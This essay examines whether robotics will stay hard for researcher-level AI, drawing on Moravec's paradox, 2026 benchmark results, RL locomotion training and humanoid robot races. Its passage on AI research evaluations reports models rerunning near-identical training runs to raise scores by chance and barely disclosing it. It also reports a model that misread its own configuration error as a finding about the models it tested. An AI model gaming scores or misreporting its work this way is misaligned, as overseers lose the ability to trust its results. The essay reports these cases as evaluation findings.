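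Extra researchers help little if they spend their time waiting for experiments. Aschenbrenner considers this probably the most important limit on automated AI research, because experiments need scarce computing power. He thinks AI researchers could get at least ten times as much out of the same computers by testing ideas at small scale and predicting which experiments were worth running. Colleagues in AI labs agreed with him that avoiding bugs and low-value experiments would reduce the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten.

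Aschenbrenner's friend James Bradbury objected that tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet a thousand or so people in the leading labs make most of the progress. Bradbury's explanation was that the academics lack computing power. Aschenbrenner answered that many academics work on the wrong problems and cannot see what the labs have learned. Neither was talking about robotics, where researchers also need physical trials.

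Ideas also get harder to find as a field advances. Aschenbrenner estimates the size of this effect from the recent history of AI. Algorithms became about 100 times more efficient in four years, while the research staff of a leading lab grew perhaps tenfold. He assumes that the logarithm of progress rises in a straight line with the logarithm of research effort, which amounts to

progress = effort^r

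If ten times the effort brings 100 times the progress, r is 2. Even if r were only 0.5 for robotics, a million times more effort would make robot learning a thousand times more efficient, as long as the researchers did not have to wait for experiments, which the formula does not account for. Aschenbrenner similarly argues that a large enough one-time increase in effort can outweigh diminishing returns, but he gives no estimate of r for robotics.

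### Which premise this view rejects

Aschenbrenner can accept premise 1, since his case does not depend on sensorimotor skill being evolutionarily recent. He can also largely accept premise 2, because robotics clearly was hard for people. But he has to deny premise 3, at least in the form the conclusion needs, that robotics stays hard no matter who works on it. He thinks robotics need not be hard for a far larger and faster research effort, even though it was hard for a limited number of people working at human speed.

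Suppose that capable robots require another 100,000 years of one person's research. Ten thousand people would need ten years. Ten million AI researchers working at ten times human speed would need about nine hours if the work divided perfectly. In practice they would need longer, because later experiments depend on the results of earlier ones and an hour-long robot test would still take an hour. Even so, they could finish far sooner than people would, without the problem being any easier.

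Defenders of the evolutionary argument therefore have to show that the remaining difficulty is something other than a shortage of thinking. One candidate is the time it takes to test designs. Moravec's explanation is that good designs are rare, so finding one may take many tests, and extra researchers do not make each test faster.

### How long robots would take to multiply

Forethought expects AI to automate research before physical work. It expects an intelligence explosion, a rapid and self-reinforcing growth in AI's mental abilities, to begin before an industrial explosion, the corresponding growth in robots and factories. It gives three reasons, none of which involves evolution. People leave plenty of records of their work on computers, while data on physical tasks are expensive to gather. AI research also covers a narrower range of tasks than manual labor, and it avoids many of the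 complications of the physical world.

Forethought also expects the industrial explosion to be slower at first:

| | AI systems | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| How fast the technology improves | Chips double in computing power per dollar about every 2 years, and algorithms double in efficiency every year or less | Efficiency doubles perhaps every 1 to 4 years |
| How fast a good design spreads | Millions of copies can run as soon as training ends | Factories need years to produce millions |
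| How long one round of growth takes | Months, to improve the software | Years, to build new factories |

Forethought expects AI to direct human workers before robots can do the physical work. It estimates that this would increase physical output about tenfold, multiplying a factor of 2 for more productive workers, 3 for better-run firms and 2 for office workers who move into manual jobs, then rounding down. These factors are uncertain, but this stage needs no progress in robotics, so the evolutionary argument does not apply to it.

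Forethought then estimates how fast robots could make more robots. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at the pace of a very productive worker would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. However, a fast-growing population of robots needs new factories, and a factory that now pays for itself over ten years would have to do so in one or two. This raises the cost of each robot, while cheap AI labor lowers it. After both adjustments, Forethought estimates that the number of robots would double in about a year. The most recent doubling took six years. A second estimate, based on the value of American factories and their annual output, gives a similar result.

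These calculations assume that AI can already control robots as well as people control their own bodies, so they are not evidence that AI will solve robotics quickly. They do suggest how much would remain to be done afterward. At one doubling a year, a million robots would become a billion in ten years. Forethought expects growth to accelerate as robots get cheaper, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the rate doubles after every three, a million robots would become a billion in about five and a half years. Even if a researcher-level AI designed an excellent robot in a few months, most households would still wait years for one.

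### How close AI is to researcher level

As of December 2026, AI is better than people at solving many clearly stated mathematical problems, but not yet at running a whole research project. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. In November, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. As recently as August, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) had counted only three problems from five well-known lists that people had solved with AI that year.

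Many of these results were also cheap. In October, OpenAI published results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems that it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these results are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. It puts the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failed attempts cost the same, all 4,000 attempts together cost between $400,000 and $4 million. Aschenbrenner had predicted this kind of mass research, but this example comes from mathematics, where hardly anyone has to wait for an experiment.

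Research on machine learning is closer to what robotics needs, and AI is weaker at it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a new training technique. Epoch AI compared the results with a technique from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both models repeated almost identical training runs to get better scores by chance. Fable 5 mentioned this only in passing, and Sol didn't mention it.

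Newer models that had probably learned about the paper in training still could not match its result, which suggests that AI has trouble both coming up with research ideas and carrying them out. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but that progress has been exceptionally fast.

Epoch AI also tests models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that require judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of the tested models' output that 22% of the runs produced no answer.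 It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

Newer models did not change this conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on Epoch's work and found that none met its standard for employees.

Poor judgment about experiments would hurt robotics research. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but when a robot fails with a new policy, the researcher has to notice, for example, that a camera was loose before concluding that the policy does not work.

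AI can already make human researchers faster, though. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and asked them to speed up a program that trains a model. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study compares two AI models on one task, so it does not measure how much faster people work with AI than without it.

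Aschenbrenner's schedule had AI engineers with blind spots arriving in 2026 or 2027, and AI that speeds up research at least tenfold arriving in 2028 or 2029. Results from 2026 are consistent with the first part, but the second would require AI to become much better at experiments.

### Why the lag in robotics does not settle the question

Robots have not kept up with these advances in reasoning. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, but he defines the term by intellectual tasks on a computer, which leaves out physical work. The lag fits Erdil's prediction that AI would automate abstract work first, but fits less well with Jang's expectation that general-purpose robots and general-purpose software would arrive together.

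The lag in robotics is only weak evidence that a researcher-level AI would find the field hard. Aschenbrenner allowed for it when he wrote that AI might automate AI research before robotics was solved. The AI researchers he had in mind do not fully exist yet, and companies have barely set the strongest existing systems to work on robots. So far the lag mostly reflects what human engineers have managed with limited data, and both sides already agree that robotics was hard for those engineers.

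The results in mathematics are also weak evidence for the optimistic side. They show that AI can quickly solve problems that people had failed to solve for decades, but they come from a field where nearly all the work is thinking, and robotics also requires other kinds of work.

Companies may also not put researcher-level AI to work on robotics right away. Aschenbrenner expects very fast progress to begin in AI research and then spread to other fields. A company with limited chips will use its AI researchers where it expects the largest return, and for some time that may be on better AI. If robots are still clumsy a year after researcher-level AI arrives, the task may be hard, or few of the AI researchers may have worked on it. A fairer test would be to give researcher-level AI several years to work on robot learning, with plenty of computing power and robots. If robots still lacked dexterity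 after that, Aschenbrenner's forecast would have failed.

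## The case that deep learning has already worn the paradox away in vision and locomotion

Another reply to the evolutionary argument is that people have already solved much of the problem. Moravec's examples of what computers lacked were perception and mobility. Engineers have since used deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, to build programs that name the objects in photographs about as well as people do, and humanoid robots that outrun the fastest sprinters. They did this without help from researcher-level AI. If ordinary research could reproduce skills this old, dexterity may not take long either, despite its long evolutionary history.

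The evidence supports this reply for recognizing objects and running on prepared ground, but less so for judging shapes and sizes or moving through unprepared places.

### How much computing power vision needs

Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, estimated how fast a computer would have to be to see. He started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it well and robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina sends signals to the brain along about a million fibers. Each fiber reports on one small patch of the image, where it signals edges and movement, and the whole retina processes about ten images per second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes

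1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied by 100,000 to get his estimate for the whole brain, 100 million MIPS or 10^14 instructions per second.

Moravec's last step, from the retina to the whole brain, is doubtful. He scaled by volume, but by his own figures the brain has 100 billion neurons, only 1,000 times the retina's 100 million. Scaling by neurons would give 10^12 instructions per second, a hundred times less than his estimate. In *Robots, After All* (2003), he called the step "a risky extrapolation". His figure for the retina is firmer, and it was enough to explain the trouble roboticists were having. Until about 1990, AI programs had 1 MIPS, a thousandth of what it would take to match the retina.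 A single image filled the computer's memory, and a serious analysis of it took hours.

Most AI researchers did not notice the shortage of computing power, because 1 MIPS was plenty for simple reasoning and for arithmetic, which people do poorly. Moravec noted that when a person does arithmetic, tens of billions of neurons together process about one digit per second. If someone could rewire them into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations per second, the brain would do a trillion calculations per second, a million times as many as a 1 MIPS computer.

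On this account, slow computers held back machine vision more than the lack of a discovery about the brain did. Robots' computers reached 1,000 MIPS around 2000 and vision improved, but programs still could not reliably tell a cat from a dog. The retina only detects edges and movement, while object recognition happens deeper in the brain and takes much more computation.

### ImageNet and learned features

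The breakthrough in recognition came in 2012, in an annual contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Contestants received about 1.2 million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, and their programs then had to label new photographs. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and the judges counted an error if all five were wrong.

| Year | Error rate of the winner | Method |
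|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | Hand-written features |
| 2011 | 25.8% | Hand-written features |
| 2012 | 15.3% | Neural network with 8 layers |
| 2014 | 6.7% | Neural network with 22 layers |
| 2015 | 3.6% | Neural network with up to 152 layers |

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto built the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. The runner-up, which used older methods, had an error rate of 26.2%. Within a few years nearly everyone in the field had switched to neural networks.

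A feature is a property of an image that helps identify what is in it. Before 2012, engineers chose the features. A typical program divided the photograph into patches, counted how many edges in each patch ran in each direction, and passed the counts to a simple classifier. Only the classifier learned from examples. If the counts left out whatever distinguishes a leopard from a jaguar, more training could not teach the classifier to tell them apart.

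Krizhevsky's network learned its features too. Its first layer slides small filters, which are grids of numbers, across the image. Each filter responds strongly wherever the image resembles its pattern, such as an edge. The second layer applies its own filters to those responses, so it can respond to combinations of edges, and later layers can respond to textures, parts of objects and whole objects. The last layer scores each of the 1,000 categories. During training, the program compares these scores with the correct label, works out how a small change to each of the network's 60 million numbers would affect the error, and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. It repeats this many times for every photograph.

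Deep learning removed the obstacle Minsky described. A programmer still could not write down how she recognizes her sister's face, but she no longer had to, because she could train a network to recognize it from labeled photographs.

The result also bears on Moravec's view that natural selection found solutions which are rare among all possible ones. Krizhevsky's network started from random numbers and trained for less than a week. Many of the filters in its first layer came to detect edges at particular angles, much like cells that physiologists had found in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. If evolution and a training program both arrive at edge detectors, the first stage of vision probably isn't a rare solution, though the later stages are harder to compare.

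Moravec was largely right about hardware. Yann LeCun and his colleagues had trained similar networks to read handwritten digits in 1989, so the basic idea was more than twenty years old. Krizhevsky trained his network on two chips made for video games, each of which could do about 1.5 trillion operations per second, or 1,500 times Moravec's figure for the retina. Besides that computing power, the network needed the contest's training data, more than a million photographs that people had labeled by hand.

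Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, practiced on the ImageNet categories and then labeled 1,500 of the test photographs himself. His error rate was about 5%, higher than that of the 2015 winner. But the contest tested knowledge of names as well as sight. The categories include more than a hundred breeds of dog, and a person who confuses two kinds of terrier can still see the dog well. Even so, recognizing everyday objects had been a standard example of what computers could not do, and Narayanan cites this breakthrough against the paradox.

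### What machines still see badly

Current AI models can describe a photograph in detail, read a chart and answer questions about both. Researchers now test them on visual tasks that need almost no knowledge to find out what they still lack.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) drew on children's textbooks and tests of visual development to collect 388 such questions for *BabyVision*. Some involve working out which line in a tangle leads to which end, or which shadow belongs to an object. In January 2026 the best model they tested, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, answered 49.7% correctly, compared with 94.1% for adults. On connecting the lines it scored 13.2%, compared with 89.5% for people. In a pilot study it was about 20% behind six-year-olds. The same model scored 92.8% on a test of college-level questions about images, which fits the pattern Moravec described in 1988.

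*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. One of its six tasks, mental rotation, requires telling a rotated copy of a shape from its mirror image. Every model scored at about chance on this task, though two of them, GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered all the math questions in the comparison correctly.

One possible explanation is that these models depend too much on language. Chen and colleagues point out that people solve many of their puzzles by tracing a path or drawing on the picture, and that a tangle of lines is hard to put into words. A description such as "a red line goes left, then down" leaves out most of what a model needs to solve the puzzle. The models they tested often lost track of a line where it crossed another.

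If models lacked something basic, larger ones would be no better at these tasks. *KidVis* (2026) reports that adding parameters did not help with six elementary visual abilities and sometimes hurt. But Tan and colleagues found that larger models were generally more accurate, though not at mental rotation. Newer models have also improved quickly. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30% on one kind of basic recognition and the later GPT-6 Astra scored 90%. All the scores in that category are multiples of ten, so it probably contains very few questions. In counting, the score rose from 10.7% to 27.5%, which is still poor.

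Some of the failures come from how images are given to the model. *ResVision* (2026) describes a method that resizes images and helps a model inspect details in context. The method raised the score of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on the BabyVision questions from about 55% to about 81%. If six-year-olds are about 20% ahead of a model that scores 49.7%, they should get between 60% and 70%, so Kimi K3 with this method would be ahead of them. That comparison is rough because the children's results come from a pilot study. But gaining 26 points from better image handling suggests that the model's earlier scores understated what it could already see. Tan and colleagues resized all their images to 512 by 512 pixels, which may also have reduced their models' accuracy.

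AI models may no longer have any trouble reading simple, clean pictures. *Lost in the Grid* (2026) tested models on puzzles in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 82.2% of the levels from a picture, and GPT-6.1 solved 61.8%. These rates changed by less than five percentage points when the models received a description in words instead. With either format, both models failed more often on levels that needed a longer plan.

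Real scenes are harder for models. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) wrote 522 questions about photographs and videos that any attentive adult can answer, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. Twenty people averaged 93.1%. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6%, up from 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. In 53% the model had misjudged something visible, in 41% it had failed to infer something hidden, and only 5% were errors of logic. When a question was about what someone could do with an object or whether something was within reach, the mistake was usually about size and fit.

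Mistakes about size and fit would matter a great deal for a robot that has to put a mug under a tap. Engineers can give robots depth sensors and train them for one particular job, so robots do not have to rely on a vision-language model alone. But engineers usually build vision-language-action models on top of a vision-language model, so they may inherit its weaknesses. Deep learning has worn the paradox away for recognizing objects, while spatial judgment is improving fast from a much lower level.

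### How a robot learns to walk in simulation

Before deep learning, engineers designed most walking controllers by hand. They wrote equations for the robot's motion, chose where each foot should land and computed the forces that would take it there. Some of these robots walked well, but the equations assumed, for example, that a foot would not slip, and an expert had to add a rule for each situation where one did.

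The usual method today is to train a policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator, in five steps.

1. Engineers build a model of the robot in a physics simulator, with the length and mass of each part and the strength of each motor. The simulator computes how the robot moves over a few thousandths of a second, then repeats the calculation.
2. They run thousands of copies at once on a graphics chip. In one minute of simulated time, 4,000 copies collect almost three days of practice.
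3. The policy controls every copy. Many times per second, it receives the joint angles, the tilt of the body and the speed that the operator wants, and it sets a target angle for each joint.
4. The simulator scores each movement. If one copy happens to lean forward a little earlier than usual on a slope and gets a better score, training makes the policy more likely to lean early on slopes. At first the robots simply fall over. After millions of such adjustments, they walk.
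5. Engineers copy the finished policy onto the physical robot, often with no further training.

A simple version of the score is

score = match to the desired speed − a × energy used − b × jerky movement − penalty for falling

where a and b are numbers that the engineers choose. Nobody tells the robot how to move its legs. If a is too small, it may learn to stamp, and if a is too large, it may stand still to save energy.

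The final step used to fail because of the simulation-to-reality gap. A simulated motor delivers exactly the force the policy specifies, but a real one responds late, heats up and loses some of its force to friction. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it reinforces any behavior that raises the score, even if that behavior works only because of an error in the simulator. If the simulated floor has slightly too much grip, the policy may learn to push off at an angle that would make a real foot slide.

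Engineers narrow the gap between simulation and reality partly by measuring the real robot and correcting the simulator. They also use domain randomization, which means giving each simulated robot different physical properties. One copy might walk on a slippery floor with three extra kilograms on its back, and another on rubber with motors that respond 20 milliseconds late. The simulator also applies random pushes. The policy's inputs don't include these settings, so training has to produce either movements that work for every version or a policy that infers the conditions from how the legs respond. This prepares the policy for the physical robot, which differs from the simulated robots much as they differ from each other.

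If domain randomization uses a very wide range of conditions, the policy learns to move cautiously everywhere, even on safe ground. The method also covers only the properties that engineers thought to vary, so a policy trained with different amounts of friction may still fail if a carpet slides along the floor.

Moravec foresaw part of this arrangement. He wrote in 1998 that large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the ones inside robots, would do the training and distill the results into programs for many machines. One robot's training can be copied to others, whereas each animal has to learn for itself. Because most of the computation happens before the robot starts walking, walking also takes far less onboard computing power than one might expect from the size of an animal's brain.

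### From ANYmal to humanoids

Much of this method came from work on ANYmal, a four-legged robot developed at ETH Zurich. ANYmal's motors contain springs, which made them hard to simulate. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues recorded how the real motors responded and trained a small neural network to predict the response. They put this network into the simulator and trained the walking policy there in a few hours on an ordinary desktop computer. The physical robot then ran at 1.5 meters per second, about 25% faster than its previous record, and another policy got it back on its feet after a fall.

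That robot ran on flat ground. A year later, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues published *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), in which ANYmal crossed mud, snow, rubble and a stream without using cameras. They had trained it in a simulation that included no mud or snow. They first trained a "teacher" policy that was given the exact shape and friction of the simulated ground. They then trained a "student" policy to copy the teacher's movements using only recent measurements of the robot's joints and balance, which are all that the real robot has. If a leg stops earlier than expected, for instance, the student can infer that it has hit a step and lift the foot higher.

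Training soon became much faster. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues ran thousands of simulated ANYmals on a single graphics chip. The robots learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on uneven ground in about twenty, so an engineer could quickly test a new score.

A robot without cameras has to touch an obstacle before it can react, so it walks slowly. In *Learning Robust Perceptive Locomotion for Quadrupedal Robots in the Wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave the four-legged robot ANYmal sensors that map the ground ahead. The map is sometimes wrong, since tall grass looks solid and deep snow looks like firm ground. They trained the robot's control policy on deliberately corrupted maps so that it learned to rely on what it felt through its legs when that conflicted with the map. ANYmal then completed a mountain hike in Switzerland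 in about the time posted on signs for hikers.

Humanoid robots are harder to keep upright because they have two small feet and a high center of gravity. Researchers now often train one policy to control the legs, trunk and arms together, which they call whole-body control. They adapt a recording of a person's movement to the robot's proportions, then reward the policy for following it without falling. In *ASAP* (2025), He, Gao and colleagues trained a policy in simulation to make a humanoid copy the celebrations and jump shots of famous athletes. They ran the policy on the physical robot, recorded where its movements differed from the simulated ones, and trained a second network to correct the simulator. After they trained the policy further in the corrected simulator, the real robot followed the athletes' movements more closely.

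Sometimes the policy learns a movement its designers did not expect. In August 2026 a small humanoid called Tien Kung Omni won a 400-meter race in 45.66 seconds while holding its hands in front of its face. Its engineers had designed a human-style arm swing, according to Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026). But fast swinging overheats the shoulder joints and uses a lot of energy. Over many rounds of simulated practice, the policy learned a posture that avoids both problems, which a designer who had only copied people would probably have missed.

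### Races between humanoids

Beijing has held public races for humanoid robots since 2025, and their results show how quickly locomotion has improved. The first half-marathon, in April 2025, went badly for most of the 21 robots. Bloomberg's *China’s first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025) describes one robot falling at the starting line, another losing its head and a third breaking into pieces. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours and 40 minutes. It fell once, used three batteries and followed a man with a signaling device on his back. Operators with joysticks ran beside most of the others. Bloomberg counted four finishers within the four-hour limit, while China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) gives a total of six.

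A year later more than 100 teams took part, and a robot called Lightning, built by the phone maker Honor, won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. It averaged 25 kilometers per hour and beat the human world record by almost seven minutes. Lightning navigated the course on its own. Another Honor robot crossed the line first, in 48:19, but it was remote-controlled. To encourage autonomy, the organizers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, which raised 48:19 to about 57:59 (Zhou, 2026, *Humanoid robots shatter human record, showcase autonomy at Beijing half marathon*). Even so, only about 40% of the robots ran autonomously.

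The course had 22 turns, slopes of up to 8% and more than ten kinds of surface, so it was more demanding than a running track. But more than 70 teams had already joined a full rehearsal the week before, according to the Beijing government's *Race to Start This Weekend!* (2026), and the robots had a lane to themselves. Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026) reports that Lightning hit a barricade near the finish and fell, and people had to help it up.

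In August 2026 more than 2,000 robots competed in the second World Humanoid Robot Games, also in Beijing. The track results below are from Global Times' *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (2026).

| Event | Best robot in 2025 | Best robot in 2026 | Men's world record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 meters | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 meters | 1:28.03 | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 meters | 6:34.40 | 2:21.64 | 3:26.00 |
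| Half-marathon | 2:40:42 | 50:26 (48:19 by remote control) | 57:20 |

Another article, Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026), gives the best 100-meter time of 2025 as "over 12 seconds", so the improvement in that event may be smaller than it looks. But the other events improved by similar factors. The best standing long jump, for example, went from 1.25 to 4.83 meters. A referee also said that more of the robots now competed autonomously, especially in the running events.

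The robots had more trouble stopping than running. Several of the sprinters in the 100-meter final, including the winner, crashed into a padded barrier behind the finish line. Some caught fire, and staff carried nearly all of them away on stretchers, according to ABC News' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026). Other robots collapsed at the starting signal or lost their balance on obstacles. Tang Jian, the chief technology officer of the company that built the winning sprinter, rated current humanoids 60 out of 100 in Yicai Global's *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (2026). He said the remaining 40 points depend on stable control over long periods.

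The relay shows how much worse robots can perform when a task becomes slightly more complicated. Only one team completed the 4 × 100 meters and reached the final, and its winning time was 4 minutes and 11 seconds. Four sprints at the record pace would take about 35 seconds. The robots could run, but they also had to hand over a baton on a track 2.1 meters wide without running into each other.

Better hardware and better control probably both contributed to these results, and race times alone don't show how much each mattered. Lightning has legs about 95 centimeters long and a liquid cooling system. Alan Fern, a roboticist at Oregon State University, thinks the half-marathon reflects the state of Chinese robot manufacturing more than any major scientific advance. But Zhou observed that many teams in 2026 used the same few models of robot and competed mainly through their software.

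### Why walking suited simulation

This kind of training works unusually well for locomotion for three reasons. First, a robot's body consists mostly of rigid parts joined by motors. Physicists have known the equations for such bodies for centuries, and a computer can solve them quickly and accurately. Cloth, dough and skin take far more computation to simulate because they change shape as they move.

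Walking also involves few contacts, usually only between the feet and the ground. Contacts are the hardest part to simulate, because forces change abruptly when two surfaces meet and a small error in friction can change whether they slip. With only one or two feet on the ground, the policy can usually correct such errors at the next step. Simulation has worked less well for handling objects, because an object in a hand touches several fingers at many shifting points.

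Finally, locomotion is simple to score. The simulator tracks the robot's speed and whether it has fallen, so it can grade billions of steps without a person watching. It is much harder to write a formula for a well-made bed or a clean pan.

Together these properties gave locomotion a nearly unlimited supply of practice, which most robot skills lack. ImageNet did the same for recognition, using labeled photographs. Both cases fit Erdil's expectation that AI will do well early wherever it can train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. But they are awkward for the evolutionary argument, because seeing and moving were its best examples of skills that are hard to engineer. They support Physical Intelligence's view that the paradox comes from scarce data. A researcher-level AI might repeat the success on other tasks if it could build good simulators for them.

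### Backflips and stairs

Skeptics reply that these races and stunts are the easy part of locomotion. In *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (Gordon, 2025), Stephanie Zhan, an investor at Sequoia Capital, applies Moravec's observation to robots. A backflip is hard for people and looks impressive, but many humanoids that can do one still have trouble climbing stairs or picking up a glass of water. Deepak Pathak, head of the robotics company Skild AI, made the same point with a video of his own robot skipping along a sidewalk: "apart from the ground, the robot is not interacting with anything."

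A robot doing a backflip on a known floor repeats nearly the same movement from the same position every time and needs no cameras, so engineers can train a policy on that movement millions of times. The stairs of an unfamiliar house may have uneven steps, loose carpet, poor light or a toy left halfway up. Pathak says that people use their eyes to "continuously correct" their movements in such places. A robot on those stairs therefore has to combine locomotion with the spatial judgment that is still difficult for AI models.

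The reply is partly out of date, because stairs are no longer a good example of what robots cannot do. ANYmal could climb them blind in 2020, and by 2022 it could use a map of the steps ahead. It has four legs, which makes falling less likely, but the same training methods now work on humanoids. The unfamiliar house is a better example, because a robot cannot practice in it beforehand and no simulator contains everything that people leave on their floors.

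Reliability is also a much stricter test than speed. Moravec reported from his experience with commercial robots that customers would reject a machine that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or rolled over someone's foot, but would forgive a mistake after six months. Lightning ran for less than an hour on a rehearsed course and still needed people to pick it up. Jonathan Hurst, a professor of robotics at Oregon State University, told the Associated Press that real progress would mean humanoids working on their own for hours in warehouses and factories. Reuters' *Humanoid robots race past humans in Beijing half-marathon, showing rapid advances* (2026) likewise cites experts who say that the skills in the race do not carry over to industrial work, which requires manual dexterity and perception of a changing environment.

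## Whether the age of a skill predicts how hard it is to engineer

Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, yet engineers have built machines that name objects and run as well as people do. This counts against premise 2 of the evolutionary argument, which holds that the longer natural selection refined a skill, the harder it is to engineer to human level. A few successes do not refute a general tendency, though, and defenders can point to everything robots still do badly. It is less clear why a skill's long evolutionary history should predict how hard it is to engineer.

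### Evolution's time and an engineer's time

John McCarthy raised this doubt in May 1976, in his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"*. Moravec had written that nerve nets must have overwhelming advantages for producing complex behavior, because all animals of more than a few cells have them. McCarthy called the inference fallacious, since "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". He acknowledged that he might have misunderstood, and that Moravec might only have been comparing nerves with hormones, the body's other way of sending signals. Moravec's essay does make that comparison. Artificial neural networks also later transformed machine vision, so nerve nets turned out to be a poor example for McCarthy's objection.

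His principle still applies to premise 2. No animal rolls on wheels, probably because blood vessels and nerves could not cross a joint that keeps turning. A wheeled robot can cross a warehouse floor without balancing, so its designers avoid much of what makes walking difficult. If natural selection took a long time to produce a skill, that shows the skill is hard to reach through small changes that must each leave a working animal. It is weaker evidence that the skill is hard for a designer, who can start from scratch. Defenders of premise 2 can answer that wheels don't help on a ladder, and that nobody has found a similar shortcut for hands.

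McCarthy also remarked that nature had only recently evolved a way of making improvements by design, presumably meaning people. If so, nobody was designing anything for nearly all of the time that Moravec counted, and there is no known rate for converting years of blind search into years of engineering. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, found the same gap in Moravec's optimistic argument that engineers should soon build intelligence because evolution had managed it. They point out that the argument also assumes that whatever is not hard for evolution is not extremely hard for engineers, and that support for this assumption has to come from outside the evolutionary record. Premise 2 makes the opposite inference, that skills that took a long time to evolve will be hard to engineer, and it needs outside support just as much.

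McCarthy's third remark was that evolution had apparently spent most of its two billion years on the lowest levels of life, perhaps on single cells that did not yet reproduce sexually. Shulman and Bostrom add that engineers can ignore much of this work. For example, computers run on electricity, so engineers don't have to reinvent the chemistry that supplies cells with energy. The best reply is to count only from the first nervous systems, as Moravec did when he dated the first brains to about a billion years ago. If abstract thought is less than 100,000 years old, sensorimotor skill is still at least 10,000 times older.

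A billion years of nervous systems amounts to an enormous search. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that about 10^25 neurons are alive at any time, roughly a tenth of them in insects. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second. To replay a billion years in one year, a computer would have to run a billion times faster than life, which takes

10^25 neurons × 10^3 operations per second × 10^9 = 10^37 operations per second

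or about 10^22 H100 chips. With simpler or more detailed models of the neuron, their estimates run from 10^31 to 10^44. Nobody is going to repeat that search, but an engineer could leave out a great deal of it. Natural selection spent much of its effort on matters such as defense against parasites, and it kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no basis for choosing among these numbers. If the saving is 25 orders of magnitude, a thousandth of one H100 would be enough. If it is 5, the job would take 10^17 chips. The size of evolution's search therefore puts almost no limit on how much searching an engineer would have to do.

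How long evolution took over a step is also a poor guide to how hard the step was. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with an example from the economist Robin Hanson. Many people each have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. You hear only about the people who succeed. In a typical success, the three hardest locks might take 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. These times are nearly equal, although one lock is a hundred times harder than another, because anyone who took longer ran out of time. The same is true when people look back on their own evolution, since they would not exist if any necessary step had taken too long.

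Hanson's example concerns breakthroughs, such as the first nerve cell, while premise 2 is mainly about later refinement. But age is an uncertain measure of refinement too. Telescopic Turnip's *The computational complexity of progress* describes a model by Artem Kaznatcheev in which some features evolve easily and others would take longer to evolve than a planet lasts. If the model is right, one skill could have reached its best possible design long ago while another of the same age is still far from it.

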